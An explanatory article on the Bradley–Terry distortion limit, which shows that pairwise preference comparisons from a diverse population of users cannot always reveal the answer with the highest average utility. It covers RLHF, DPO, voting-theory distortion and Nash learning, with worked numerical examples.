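# Why pairwise preference comparisons cannot recover average user utility: the Bradley–Terry distortion limit

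## Pairwise comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model and average utility

The Bradley–Terry distortion limit is a theorem about training language models on human preferences. It applies when a developer wants a model's answers to be as valuable as possible to its users on average, but learns about those users only by asking which of two answers they prefer. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) proved that even unlimited comparisons can leave the developer unable to find the best answer, and they calculated how much average value can be lost as a result. The theorem draws on the statistics of paired comparisons and on voting theory.

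### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model first learns to continue text from a large body of writing. Developers then adjust it using human feedback, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), describes the usual routine, in which an annotator sees a prompt and two candidate answers and marks the better one. Feedback can also take other forms, such as numerical ratings or written critiques. Some developers ask for a ranking of several answers, though they often split the ranking into pairs. Each record in the resulting long list shows that someone preferred one answer to another on a given prompt.

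RLHF turns this list into a trained model in two steps. The first is to fit a reward model, a function r that gives every answer a score. Developers assume that an annotator prefers answer x to answer y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. They then use maximum likelihood estimation to find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the sum, over all records, of log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser))). A record in which the winner scores 3 points more than the loser adds 0.05 to the sum, and one in which the winner scores 3 points less adds 3.05, so the largest penalties come from records where the scores strongly favour the loser. Developers fit a single reward model to everyone's choices, without using information about which annotator made which choice.

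The second step adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high rewards. A model's policy is its probability distribution over answers. The new policy π must stay near the reference policy π_ref, which is the model before preference training. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over answers of π(x) log(π(x)/π_ref(x)). It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts weight on answers that the reference policy rarely gives. Moving all probability onto an answer that the reference policy gives half the time gives a divergence of log 2, or about 0.7, compared with about 6.9 for an answer it gives once in a thousand times.

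Developers normally penalize divergence by subtracting λ times its value from the reward. Gölz and colleagues instead set a hard cap on the divergence, the KL budget τ, so that they can compare different methods on equal terms. They show that the choice matters little, because a policy that is optimal under some penalty is also optimal under a cap equal to its own divergence.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, skips the separate reward model. With a penalty λ, the best policy for a given reward r is proportional to π_ref(x) · e^(r(x)/λ). Solving for r gives every policy π an implied reward, λ log(π(x)/π_ref(x)), up to a constant. DPO substitutes this expression for r in the sum above and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. It therefore optimises the same objective. Gölz and colleagues show that the two methods also coincide when annotators disagree,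 so what they prove about RLHF also holds for DPO.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The curve σ comes from a much older model of contests. According to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. Each player has a positive strength, and a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 with probability 3/(3 + 1). The logarithm of a strength is a utility, and in terms of utilities the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two. For answers and users the model reads:

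P(user prefers x to y) = σ(β(u(x) − u(y)))

Here u(x) is the utility of answer x to this user, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly utility governs choice. With β close to 0 the user all but tosses a coin. As β grows without limit the user picks the better answer every time. The values in between look like this:

| Utility gap u(x) − u(y) | β = 1 | β = ln 99 ≈ 4.6 |
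|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 61.3% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 90.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 99.0% |

At β = 1, a user who compares the best possible answer with the worst possible one still picks the worst more than a quarter of the time, which seems too careless for most purposes. At β = ln 99, the user makes that mistake 1% of the time. Gölz and colleagues use this value to put their result into perspective, but they assumed it rather than estimating it from data. When utility runs from 0 to 1, β is the logarithm of the odds that a user picks the best answer over the worst, so its meaning depends on the scale of utility. On a scale from 0 to 10, the user with β = ln 99 would have a β of 0.46.

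The notation invites two mistakes. Gölz and colleagues call β a temperature, but it multiplies the utility difference, whereas a temperature in physics would divide it, so a high β means orderly choices and is strictly an inverse temperature. And the DPO literature uses the letter β for the penalty λ of the previous section, a setting that the developer chooses and that has nothing to do with how randomly people answer. (Halpern and colleagues write η for the β of this theorem and keep β for the reciprocal of the penalty.)

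For a single user the model is very informative. Suppose one person compares x and y again and again, each time afresh, and prefers x in a share p of the comparisons. Turning the formula round gives

u(x) − u(y) = log(p/(1 − p)) / β

so a share of 90.9% at β = ln 99 reveals a gap of 0.5. A thousand independent comparisons would pin down a gap of 0.1 with a standard error of about 0.014, and a hundred times as many would shrink the error to a tenth of that. Gaps also add up. Someone who knows the gap between x and y and the gap between y and z knows the gap between x and z, and needs no direct comparison of the two.

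If every utility rises by 0.1, no probability changes, so the data determine the utilities only up to an added constant, as Fang and colleagues note. If the developer doesn't know β, the units of the utilities are also unknown. Neither the constant nor the units affect which answer is best.

If a thousand people have identical utilities, one comparison from each is as informative as a thousand comparisons from one of them. The comparisons from different people may be more informative, because a person who remembers her first choice and repeats it adds nothing new. Standard RLHF suits exactly this case, in which annotators share the same utilities and their answers differ only by chance.

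### Many users, one win rate

One user may want a short answer and another a thorough one, without either being mistaken. Gölz and colleagues therefore model a population of users in which each person has their own utility for every possible answer to a prompt. They fix a single prompt and allow each answer any score, which sets aside how a model generalises from one prompt to another. Each comparison comes from a new, unidentified user, who sees two answers drawn independently from a distribution μ and chooses between them according to the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to that user's own utilities.

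With enough data, the developer learns the win rate of x against y for each pair of answers, which is the share of comparisons that x wins across the whole population. This win rate is the mean of σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) over users, so it averages many points on the S-shaped curve. But the developer wants to know each answer's average utility, which is the mean of u(x) over all users. For a model that answers at random according to a policy, average utility is also averaged over the model's answers. Adding up different people's utilities assumes that they share a common scale, which is debatable.

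Because the Bradley–Terry curve is not a straight line, the average of users' choice probabilities generally differs from the choice probability at their average utility gap. Let β = ln 99, and suppose that half of the users value x above y by 1 while the other half value y above x by 0.5. The first half choose x 99% of the time and the second half 9.1% of the time, for a win rate of 54.1%. The true average gap is 0.25 in favour of x, but a developer who applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the win rate as if all users were the same gets a gap of 0.035. The estimate is too low because a choice probability cannot exceed 100%, so the first group's strong preference raises the win rate only slightly more than a weaker one would.

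Statisticians call such a population a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, and Fang and colleagues describe mixtures as notoriously hard to analyse. The reward model in RLHF instead has a single score per answer, and Gölz and colleagues say that it represents the utilities of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's choices at once. In the example, x correctly comes out ahead, but nothing so far guarantees this in general.

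### Distortion

To measure what can go wrong, Gölz and colleagues take over the notion of distortion from voting theory. Consider first a developer who may choose any policy at all. For a given population, divide the average utility of the best answer by the average utility that the method in question achieves when the number of comparisons goes to infinity. The distortion of the method is the largest value of this ratio over all populations (strictly, the least upper bound):

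distortion = sup over populations of [best average utility / average utility achieved]

A method with distortion 1 always finds an answer with the highest possible average utility. A method with distortion 2 always achieves at least half of the highest possible average utility, but for some populations it achieves only half or arbitrarily close to half. The definition assumes unlimited data so that distortion measures the loss caused by what comparisons can never reveal, rather than by what a small sample happens to miss.

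If the reference policy π_ref hardly ever gives the best answer, no method can move the model to that answer within a KL budget τ, so this shortfall should not count against RLHF. The numerator therefore becomes the highest average utility of any policy within the budget τ of π_ref, and the worst case is taken over reference policies and budgets as well as populations. The earlier definition is the special case in which the budget is too large to constrain the policy.

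Gölz and colleagues reject a benchmark that would compare each method only with policies that move no further from the reference than the method itself did. They do so because a method that returned the reference policy unchanged would be compared only with itself and would score a perfect 1.

Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where zero utility lies. Average utilities of 0.2 and 0.1 have a ratio of 2, while 1.0 and 0.9, which differ by the same amount, have a ratio of about 1.1. Distortion is also a worst-case measure. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) points out that a voting rule's distortion depends on the profile where the rule performs worst, however rarely that profile occurs in practice.

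### What rankings leave out

Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced distortion in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (2006) with software agents in mind. Such an agent can assign an exact utility to each candidate, but an election uses only its ranking. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues observe in *Optimal Social Choice Functions* (2012) that people find it difficult to assign numbers to options and much easier to rank them. Developers of language models ask for comparisons for the same reason.

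The loss can occur with only two options. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, a survey by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), gives an example in which half of the voters rank a above b and half rank b above a. Suppose the rule breaks this tie by electing a. The voters who ranked a first could be almost indifferent, with a utility of about 1/2 for each option, while the others have a utility of 1 for b and 0 for a. Then the average utility is about 3/4 for b and 1/4 for a, a loss by a factor of about 3. Electing b carries the same risk, because the utilities could be reversed. Tossing a coin gives an expected average utility of about 1/2 in either case, which reduces the factor to about 1.5.

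The worst-case loss of utility grows with the number of options. Researchers usually assume that each voter's utilities sum to 1, so that nobody counts for more by having larger numbers. Under plurality voting, the option with the most first places wins. With m options and n voters, the winner has at least n/m first places, and each of those voters values it at 1/m or more, so its total utility is at least n/m². No option can have a total above n, so the best option's total is at most m² times the winner's. Anshelevich and colleagues report that no rule without randomness improves on this order of growth. The Borda count, which awards points by position in each ranking, has no finite bound. With four options, one that every voter ranks second can win even if it is worth nothing to anyone.

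Randomised rules can reduce distortion, but Boutilier and colleagues proved that every such rule has a distortion of at least the order of √m, and they found one that comes close to this bound. For example, suppose there are 100 options and 1,000 voters, divided into ten blocs of 100 that each have a different favourite. Any rule must give at least one of the ten favourites a chance of 10% or less. Suppose the bloc behind that option values it at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 900 voters value every option at 0.01. That option then has a total utility of 109 and every other option has 9, so the rule achieves at most 19 in expectation, and the best option is almost 6 times better. With 10,000 options and a hundred such blocs, the ratio exceeds 50. If utilities need not sum to 1, *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) shows that the unavoidable distortion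 rises to the order of m, the same order as picking an option at random without using the rankings.

A language model can give an enormous number of answers to one prompt, so a guarantee that weakens as the number of alternatives m grows would be of little use. The problem arises in all these cases because rankings don't record how strongly voters hold their preferences, so a voter who cares a great deal can submit the same ranking as one who is breaking a tie.

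Bradley–Terry choices do hold some information about the strength of a preference, because voters make random errors less often when the utility gap is larger. At β = ln 99, voters choose the better answer 51% of the time when the gap is 0.01 and 99% of the time when it is 1, whereas an error-free voter would report the same ranking in both cases. In the earlier election between a and b, the indifferent half of the voters now split evenly and the other half choose b 99% of the time, so b wins 74.5% of the comparisons instead of tying with a. Gölz and colleagues found that with such choices the distortion no longer has to grow with the number of answers.

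Caragiannis and Procaccia observed in 2011 that if each person voted for a single option with a probability equal to its utility, an option's expected share of the votes would be exactly its average utility. With enough voters, the option with the highest average utility would win, however much people disagreed. This works because the probability is a linear function of utility, so its average across people depends only on their average utility.

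The Bradley–Terry curve is close to a straight line only when β is small. At β = 1, a utility gap of 0.5 lifts the chance of being chosen 12 points above one half, and a gap of 1 lifts it 23 points, nearly twice as much. At β = ln 99, the same gaps lift it 41 and 49 points, so a user who cares twice as much doesn't raise the win rate much more. Gölz and colleagues proved, for the case of one comparison per user, that this flattening is enough to prevent the comparisons from identifying the best answer.

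## Why unlimited comparisons can leave the best answer hidden

With unlimited data, a developer knows every win rate exactly. If each user gives only one comparison, there is nothing more to learn. A win rate averages σ(β × gap) over users, where a user's gap is u(a) − u(b), so it can understate the mean gap. Aiyer and Shao (2026) point out in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that an answer can even lose most of its comparisons with another and still have the higher average utility.

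Suppose β = ln 99 and 15% of users value a at 1 and b at 0, while the other 85% value b at 0.1 and a at 0. The minority choose a 99% of the time and the majority choose it 38.7% of the time, so a wins only 47.8% of comparisons. Yet its average utility is 0.15, against 0.085 for b. With these utilities, a has the higher average utility when the minority exceeds 9.1% of users, but it wins most comparisons only when the minority exceeds 18.7%. Between those shares, b wins most comparisons despite its lower average utility.

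The same win rate can also come from a population in which the losing answer really is worse, so a developer can't reliably correct for this problem by favouring an answer that narrowly loses.

### The tie example

When the minority makes up 18.7% of users, the two answers tie:

win rate of a = 0.1873 × 0.99 + 0.8127 × 0.3871 = 0.50

The average utility of a is 0.187, and that of b is 0.1 × 0.813 = 0.081. So a is 2.30 times as valuable to the average user, but the comparisons show no difference between them.

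A second world swaps the labels, so 18.7% of users value b at 1 and a at 0, and the rest value a at 0.1 and b at 0. The win rate is again 50%, but now b is 2.30 times as valuable as a on average. In both worlds every comparison is an independent fair coin toss, so no number of comparisons can reveal which world is the real one.

Any method of turning comparisons into a policy must therefore behave the same way in both worlds. Always choosing a yields an average utility of 0.081 in the second world, where choosing b would yield 0.187. Always choosing b carries the same risk in the first world. The safest policy gives each answer half the time. Its average utility is 0.134 in either world, and the best answer's is 1.39 times as high.

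The developer in this example may know that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, what β is, and even that the population is one of these two. The only obstacle is that users differ. Gölz and colleagues contrast this with an earlier result, in which the best policy was indeterminate because the developer did not know how utilities turn into choices. Evidence from outside the comparisons, which the theorem does not cover, could still help. For example, the developer might have independent reasons to think that a few users care intensely about a.

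Whether comparisons with a third answer, c, help depends on how users value it. If c is worthless to everyone, both a and b beat it 59.2% of the time, so the two worlds remain indistinguishable. If everyone instead valued c at 1, a would win 10.2% of its comparisons with c and b only 1.5%, so we could tell the worlds apart, but c would then be the best answer in either world.

The problem can also arise without an exact tie. Suppose that 27% of users value a at 1 and b at 0, while 73% value b at 0.365 and a at 0. The average utilities are almost equal, at about 0.27 each, but b wins 62% of the comparisons. This is the most extreme case possible when β = ln 99, so an answer that wins more than 62% of its comparisons with another must have the higher average utility. At any win rate between 38% and 62%, either answer could have the higher average utility, depending on the population.

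### From two answers to many

With two answers, a coin toss finds the better one half the time, so no population can force a loss by more than a factor of 2. To make the loss larger, Gölz and colleagues add more mediocre answers, so that a guess is less likely to hit the good one. Their population has m answers, called a and b₁ to bₘ₋₁. The minority value a at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority value a at 0 and each of the other answers at a small number ε. The shares of the two groups are

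minority: (σ(βε) − 1/2) / (σ(β) + σ(βε) − 1)

majority: (σ(β) − 1/2) / (σ(β) + σ(βε) − 1)

and the tie example is the case m = 2 and ε = 0.1. (Where the paper's appendix first displays this population, it gives both groups the minority's share. That is a misprint, and the calculation below it uses the shares given here.)

In this population every win rate is 50%. When a is compared with one of the b answers, each minority user's probability of choosing a is above one half by σ(β) − 1/2, and each majority user's is below one half by σ(βε) − 1/2. The two groups' shares of the population are inversely proportional to these amounts, so the differences cancel in the average. When two b answers are compared, every user values them equally and chooses each with probability 1/2.

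Any of the m answers could play the part of a, which makes m possible worlds. The data have the same distribution in all of them, namely a list of pairs with a fair coin toss for each. A method must therefore choose each answer with the same probability in every world. These m probabilities add up to 1, so at least one answer has a probability of 1/m or less. Consider the world in which this neglected answer is the good one. With ε = 0.1 and β = ln 99, the method achieves an average utility of at most

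0.187 × 1/m + 0.081 × (1 − 1/m)

when 0.187 was available. The loss grows with m as follows:

| Number of answers m | Chance of guessing the good answer | Unavoidable loss factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.39 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.04 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.30 |

Gölz and colleagues use a slightly looser estimate that leaves out the factor 1 − 1/m. It gives only 1.07 for two answers, but the difference vanishes as m grows.

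The argument covers policies that answer at random, because the probability of choosing an answer includes the model's own randomness. The answer a method is least likely to choose may also change as data arrive, for example between a thousand comparisons and a million. Since there are only m answers, at least one of them has a probability of 1/m or less at infinitely many sample sizes. This is enough for the argument because distortion is defined as the worst value that keeps recurring as the data grow.

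The loss depends on the proportion of answers that are good, not on the total number of answers. If a tenth of all possible answers were paraphrases of a, and the minority valued each at 1, a guess would succeed a tenth of the time and the loss would be 2.04 however large m was. A large m is realistic for a language model, but the assumption that the minority wants only a tiny fraction of the answers is stronger.

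Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, restate the theorem for a developer who can choose each pair based on earlier results. Choosing pairs this way doesn't help, because every pair's result is a fair coin toss in all m worlds. The restated theorem also holds at every sample size, so stopping early doesn't help either.

Brodkey and colleagues also consider a developer who can observe something about each user, such as account settings, and give different users different answers. If this information is unrelated to preferences, using it doesn't help, because a policy that varies with it has the same average utility as a single policy that mixes the answers in the same proportions. Information related to preferences can help. In the tie example, a developer who could tell the two groups apart would give a to the minority and b to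 the majority, for an average utility of 0.27, which is higher than any single answer can achieve.

The proof does not depend on a KL constraint. Brodkey and colleagues use a reference policy that gives all m answers equally often and a KL budget of log m. Even a policy that always gives the same answer has a KL divergence of exactly log m from this reference, so the budget permits every policy. The definition of distortion for language models takes the worst case over reference policies and budgets, so the bound applies to that definition too.

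### The slope of the curve

The factor of 2.30 arises because small utility gaps affect the win rate more per unit of utility than large ones do. In the tie example, a member of the minority has a utility gap of 1 and raises the expected win rate by 0.49. A member of the majority has a gap of 0.1 and lowers it by 0.113, or 1.13 per unit of utility. Each unit of utility therefore counts 2.30 times as much in the majority's small gaps as in the minority's large ones, so the comparisons tie only when the minority has 2.30 times as much total utility at stake as the majority.

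For a general ε, the average utility of a divided by that of any other answer is

(σ(βε) − 1/2) / (ε × (σ(β) − 1/2))

The curve is steepest at 0, so this ratio rises as ε shrinks. At β = ln 99:

| Majority's utility ε | Size of the minority | Average utility of a | Average utility of each other answer | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 41.4% | 0.414 | 0.217 | 1.91 | 0.197 |
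| 0.1 | 18.7% | 0.187 | 0.081 | 2.30 | 0.106 |
| 0.01 | 2.3% | 0.023 | 0.010 | 2.34 | 0.013 |

When t is small, σ(t) is close to 1/2 + t/4. As ε tends to 0, the numerator therefore behaves like βε/4, ε cancels, and the ratio tends to (β/4)/(σ(β) − 1/2). Substituting σ(β) − 1/2 = (1 − e^−β)/(2(1 + e^−β)) gives

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

Gölz and colleagues proved that, for any β > 0, no method can guarantee a lower distortion than this when each user gives one comparison and the number of answers is large. For any given method, some populations bring its loss as close to this factor as one likes, provided that m is large enough and ε small enough. The bound cannot be raised, because Nash learning attains it. If each user gives several comparisons, the proof no longer covers every method, because the pattern within one person's choices may reveal the special answer.

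The limit is the ratio of two slopes on the curve that plots the chance of choosing x over y against the utility gap between them. It equals the slope at a gap of 0, which is β/4, divided by the average slope between gaps of 0 and 1, which is σ(β) − 1/2. If the curve were a straight line, the slopes would be equal and the limit would be 1, so no average utility would be lost.

The worst ratios and the largest absolute losses occur in different populations, so which population would worry a developer depends on which measure they care about. When ε is 0.01, a is 2.34 times as good as its rivals but only 0.013 better on a scale from 0 to 1, because hardly anyone gets much from any answer. The difference in a tie is largest, at 0.197, when ε is about 0.37, but the ratio there is only 1.91. The ratios also depend on where zero utility lies.

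### How the limit depends on β

The next table gives the limit for several values of β. Its last column covers the case of only two answers and unlimited data, and shows the range of win rates at which either answer could have the higher average utility.

| β | Chance of choosing the best possible answer over the worst | Slope at gap 0 | Average slope from 0 to 1 | Limit on distortion | Win rates that decide nothing |
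|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.25 | 0.231 | 1.08 | 49.5% to 50.5% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.50 | 0.381 | 1.31 | 47.3% to 52.7% |
| ln 99 ≈ 4.6 | 99.0% | 1.15 | 0.490 | 2.34 | 38.0% to 62.0% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.50 | 0.500 | 5.00 | 26.1% to 73.9% |

No method can guarantee more than 43% of the best average utility when the limit is 2.34, or more than 20% when it is 5.

More careful users make the problem worse because users' mistakes reveal how much they care. As β grows, users make the right choice almost every time even when little is at stake, so weak preferences become hard to tell from strong ones. The average slope from 0 to 1 never exceeds 1/2, while the slope at 0 grows in proportion to β, so for large β the limit is close to β/2.

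If users never made mistakes, the limit would be infinite. With a fixed number of answers, m, the loss stays finite, because picking an answer at random always gives at least 1/m of the best average utility. The coin-toss argument then gives a loss of mR/(R + m − 1), where R is the limit in the table. As β grows, this loss approaches m, which is the same order as the unavoidable distortion of voting rules that use only rankings when voters' utilities need not sum to 1.

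As β approaches 0, the limit falls towards 1. For small β it is about 1 + β²/12, which is 1.0008 at β = 0.1. The choice curve is then almost straight between gaps of −1 and 1, so the win rate is close to 1/2 + β × (mean gap)/4. A developer can estimate the mean gap from the win rate almost without error, however much users disagree.

This takes a lot of data, because such users answer nearly at random. Suppose that everyone prefers x to y by 0.1. At β = ln 99, x wins 61.3% of comparisons, and about 75 comparisons put the expected result two standard errors from a tie. At β = 1, the developer needs about 1,600. At β = 0.1, x wins only 50.25% of the time, and the developer needs about 160,000. The number needed grows like 1/β².

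The guarantees that allow for finite samples weaken as β shrinks. Gölz and colleagues include an error term for Nash learning that grows like 1/β, and Brodkey and colleagues find the same for their own training method. In their bound, an error in the estimated margin (the chance of winning minus the chance of losing) can reduce average utility by up to 2/β times the error. For an error of 0.01, the loss is up to about 0.004 at β = ln 99 and up to 0.2 at β = 0.1.

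Distortion doesn't account for the number of comparisons needed. At β = 0, every comparison is a coin toss whatever the utilities are, so no amount of data helps. The unavoidable distortion with m answers therefore jumps from almost 1 when β is just above 0 to m when β = 0.

### Other choice curves

The tie example does not depend on the exact shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. Halpern and colleagues consider a general model in which a user chooses x over y with probability F(u(x) − u(y)). They state that unless F is linear, win rates cannot reliably identify the answer with the highest average utility, even with only two answers.

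Two populations can produce the same win rate but have different mean utility gaps. This alone does not show that the best answer is hidden, because the mean gap might be positive in both populations. To show that, consider a tie, where each answer wins half the comparisons. Let F(t) be the chance that a user chooses an answer whose utility is higher by t, and let f(t) = F(t) − 1/2 be the amount by which that chance exceeds one half. Assume that F is increasing and treats both answers alike, so that f(−t) = −f(t). If F is not a straight line, there are two positive gaps s and t for which f(t)/t > f(s)/s.

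Suppose the users form two groups whose sizes are in the ratio f(t) to f(s). Everyone in the first group prefers a by s, and everyone in the second prefers b by t. The first group raises a's win rate in proportion to f(t) × f(s), and the second lowers it by the same amount, so the result is a tie. The first group's total preference for a is proportional to s × f(t), and the second group's total preference for b is proportional to t × f(s). The first total is larger, so a has the higher average utility. Swapping the labels a and b gives another tie, but with b having the higher average utility.

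The shape of F determines only how much the developer can lose. Some models of comparison use the normal cumulative curve instead of σ. If users chose the best answer over the worst 99% of the time under that model, the same construction would give a limit of 1.89 rather than 2.34. The limit therefore depends on both the assumed curve and the assumed error rate.

### Mixtures of ranking models

Statisticians knew before this theorem that data from a mixed population may not reveal its makeup. A model is identifiable if different parameters always produce different distributions of data. For a mixture, the parameters are the utilities of each type of user and the share of each type. Fang and colleagues distinguish strict identifiability, which must hold for every choice of parameters, from generic identifiability, which allows exceptions on a set of measure zero. Under both definitions, parameters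 that differ only in the order of the types count as the same.

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) studies users who provide complete rankings. In the Plackett–Luce model, a user picks a first choice from all the alternatives with probabilities proportional to their strengths, then picks a second choice from those that remain in the same way, and so on. With two alternatives, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The paper proves that a mixture of k types is not identifiable with 2k − 1 or fewer alternatives. A mixture of two types is therefore not identifiable with three or fewer alternatives, but the paper shows that it is strictly identifiable with four or more.

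As in the tie example, their proof makes all alternatives but one equally strong. Only the position of the remaining alternative then matters, so with 2k − 1 alternatives each type reduces to a list of 2k − 1 probabilities, one for each position. Any 2k such lists must satisfy a linear relation. Zhao and colleagues chose the types so that k of the coefficients in this relation are positive and k are negative. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two different mixtures of k types that assign the same probability to every ranking.

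Earlier researchers had fitted four types of voter, or voting blocs, to an Irish election with five candidates. Zhao and colleagues warned that a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well, because five is less than 2 × 4 − 1 = 7.

Ambiguity about user types need not matter to a developer who only wants the answer with the highest average utility. *MoPLEx* (2026), a paper on aligning models with several objectives, gives an example with four answers in which half of the users rank them A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. Every pairwise win rate would be the same if half ranked them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. In both populations, A and B each come first for half of the users and second for the other half, while C and D split third and fourth place in the same way. If utility depended only on rank, each answer's average utility would be the same in both populations,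 so a developer could ignore the difference. In the tie example, the ambiguity is harmful because populations with the same win rates have different best answers. Gölz and colleagues present their theorem as measuring the utility lost in such cases, which the earlier results did not do.

Other results on mixtures are more encouraging. Zhao and colleagues also proved that with six or more alternatives, complete rankings generically identify mixtures of many types, up to 24 with ten alternatives. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved generic identifiability for mixtures of two Bradley–Terry types. The population behind the distortion limit also has two types, but all of its answers except one are exactly equal for every user, and a generic result may exclude such a coincidence.

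A developer who knew that there were only two types could therefore often recover both, along with the average utilities. But the theorem allows any population, and as the number of types grows, there are soon too few win rates to identify them. Ten answers have 45 win rates between them. Describing two types takes 19 numbers, nine utility differences for each type and one for their shares, but describing five types takes 49. With more unknowns than win rates, different populations must fit the same data. In practice, recovery can fail with fewer types. *MoPLEx* trained a small language model on synthetic data with two to four clusters of users, and with pairwise comparisons alone the model did no better than random guessing once there were three clusters. When users ranked more answers at a time, the model could identify the clusters.

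## The case for Nash learning, which reaches the limit

No training method can guarantee a distortion below the limit. Nash learning attains the limit exactly, while standard RLHF can do considerably worse. Gölz and colleagues therefore consider the loss tolerable with the right algorithm. At β = ln 99, Nash learning achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility, which they call "a quite reasonable worst-case guarantee". On this view, developers can keep collecting ordinary comparisons but should change how they train on them.

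*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Munos, Valko and colleagues, replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates how often people prefer the first. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so if x scores above y and y above z, x must score above z. But in a population, most people can prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, even if each person ranks the answers consistently. A preference model can represent such a cycle.

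### A game between two policies

Imagine two players who each choose a policy within the KL budget τ. Each policy produces an answer, and a random user compares the two. The first player's payoff is the margin:

M(x, y) = p(x beats y) − p(y beats x)

A win rate of 60% gives a margin of 0.2. The second player's payoff is the same number with the opposite sign, so the game is zero-sum. Nash learning selects the policy whose worst average margin against any permitted rival is as high as possible:

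π_Nash = argmax over π₁ of [min over π₂ of E M(x₁, x₂)]

Here x₁ comes from π₁, x₂ comes from π₂, and both policies must stay within the budget. If both players use this policy, neither can gain by switching to another, so it is a Nash equilibrium.

When the budget permits every policy and one answer beats all the others, the solution is to give that answer every time. But the win rates can instead form a cycle. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* with three people and three colours. Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green. Bob's order is green, red, blue, and Carla's is blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. The colours are in symmetrical positions, so the solution is to give each a third of the time.

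Unequal groups make the solution less obvious. Suppose that 40% of users are like Ana, 35% are like Bob and 25% are like Carla. Everyone has a utility of 1 for their first choice, 0.5 for their second and 0 for their last, and β = ln 99. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives these results:

| Comparison | Win rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Red against blue | 68.4% | 0.368 |
| Blue against green | 59.4% | 0.188 |
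| Green against red | 54.9% | 0.098 |

Let r, b and g be the probabilities that the policy gives to red, blue and green. Its average margins against the three simplest rivals are:

against a rival that always answers red: 0.098g − 0.368b

against a rival that always answers blue: 0.368r − 0.188g

against a rival that always answers green: 0.188b − 0.098r

None of these lines can be negative at the solution, or that rival would win. So no colour can have a probability of zero. If g were 0, for instance, the first line would force b to be 0, and then the third would be negative. Multiplying the three lines by r, b and g respectively and adding the results gives zero. Since no line is negative and all three probabilities are positive, each line must be zero. The solution gives each colour a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, which is 29% for red, 15% for blue and 56%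 for green.

Red has the highest average utility, at 0.575, yet the policy gives green more than half of the probability. Only blue beats green, and a modest share of red offsets blue's advantage because red beats blue easily. The policy's average utility is 0.50, or 87% of red's.

Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984, and note that others have since rediscovered it under different names. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning produces maximal lotteries when nothing ties the model to a reference policy. The version with a KL budget generalises the rule by restricting both players.

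Their case for the method rests on majority rule rather than average utility. In another of their examples, three of five people rank blue first, then red, then green, and the other two rank red first, then green, then blue. A maximal lottery always picks blue, the majority's favourite, but red could have higher average utility. If the three value blue at 1 and red at 0.9, while the two value red at 1 and blue at 0, the averages are 0.94 for red and 0.60 for blue. This example assumes that people always choose according to their rankings. With Bradley–Terry choices at β = ln 99, the three would often pick red over blue because they value them almost equally. Red would then win 63% of the comparisons with blue, and Nash learning would choose red.

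### Why the loss never exceeds the limit

The proof by Gölz and colleagues has three steps. The first, which they call the linearisation lemma, traps every win rate between two linear functions of average utility. Write U(x) for the average utility of x and s for σ(β) − 1/2, so that β/4 and s are the two slopes from the lower bound. For any two answers x and y:

s·U(x) − (β/4)·U(y) ≤ p(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)·U(x) − s·U(y)

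To prove the upper bound, consider a single user. If she values x at least as much as y, her choice probability lies on the concave half of the curve, which stays below its tangent at 0. Her probability of choosing x therefore exceeds 1/2 by at most (β/4)(u(x) − u(y)). Utilities are never negative, so replacing β/4 with the smaller number s in front of u(y) cannot lower this bound. If she values y more, her choice probability lies on the convex half, which stays below the line joining its points at gaps of −1 and 0. The bound is then s(u(x) − u(y)), and replacing s with β/4 in front of u(x) cannot lower it. In both cases, the bound becomes (β/4)·u(x) − s·u(y).

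That expression is linear in the user's utilities, so averaging it over all users gives the same expression in terms of average utilities. A curved choice function normally prevents this step. Swapping x and y gives the lower bound. In the tie example, the lemma bounds b's win rate against a between 32.5% and 50.2%. The true rate is 50%, so the upper bound is nearly exact in the kind of population where comparisons are least informative.

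The second step is to show that the game has value 0. Both players choose from the same policies, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Neither can guarantee a positive average margin, because the other could use the same policy and they can't both win. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the first player can therefore guarantee an average margin of at least 0. So the Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every permitted rival.

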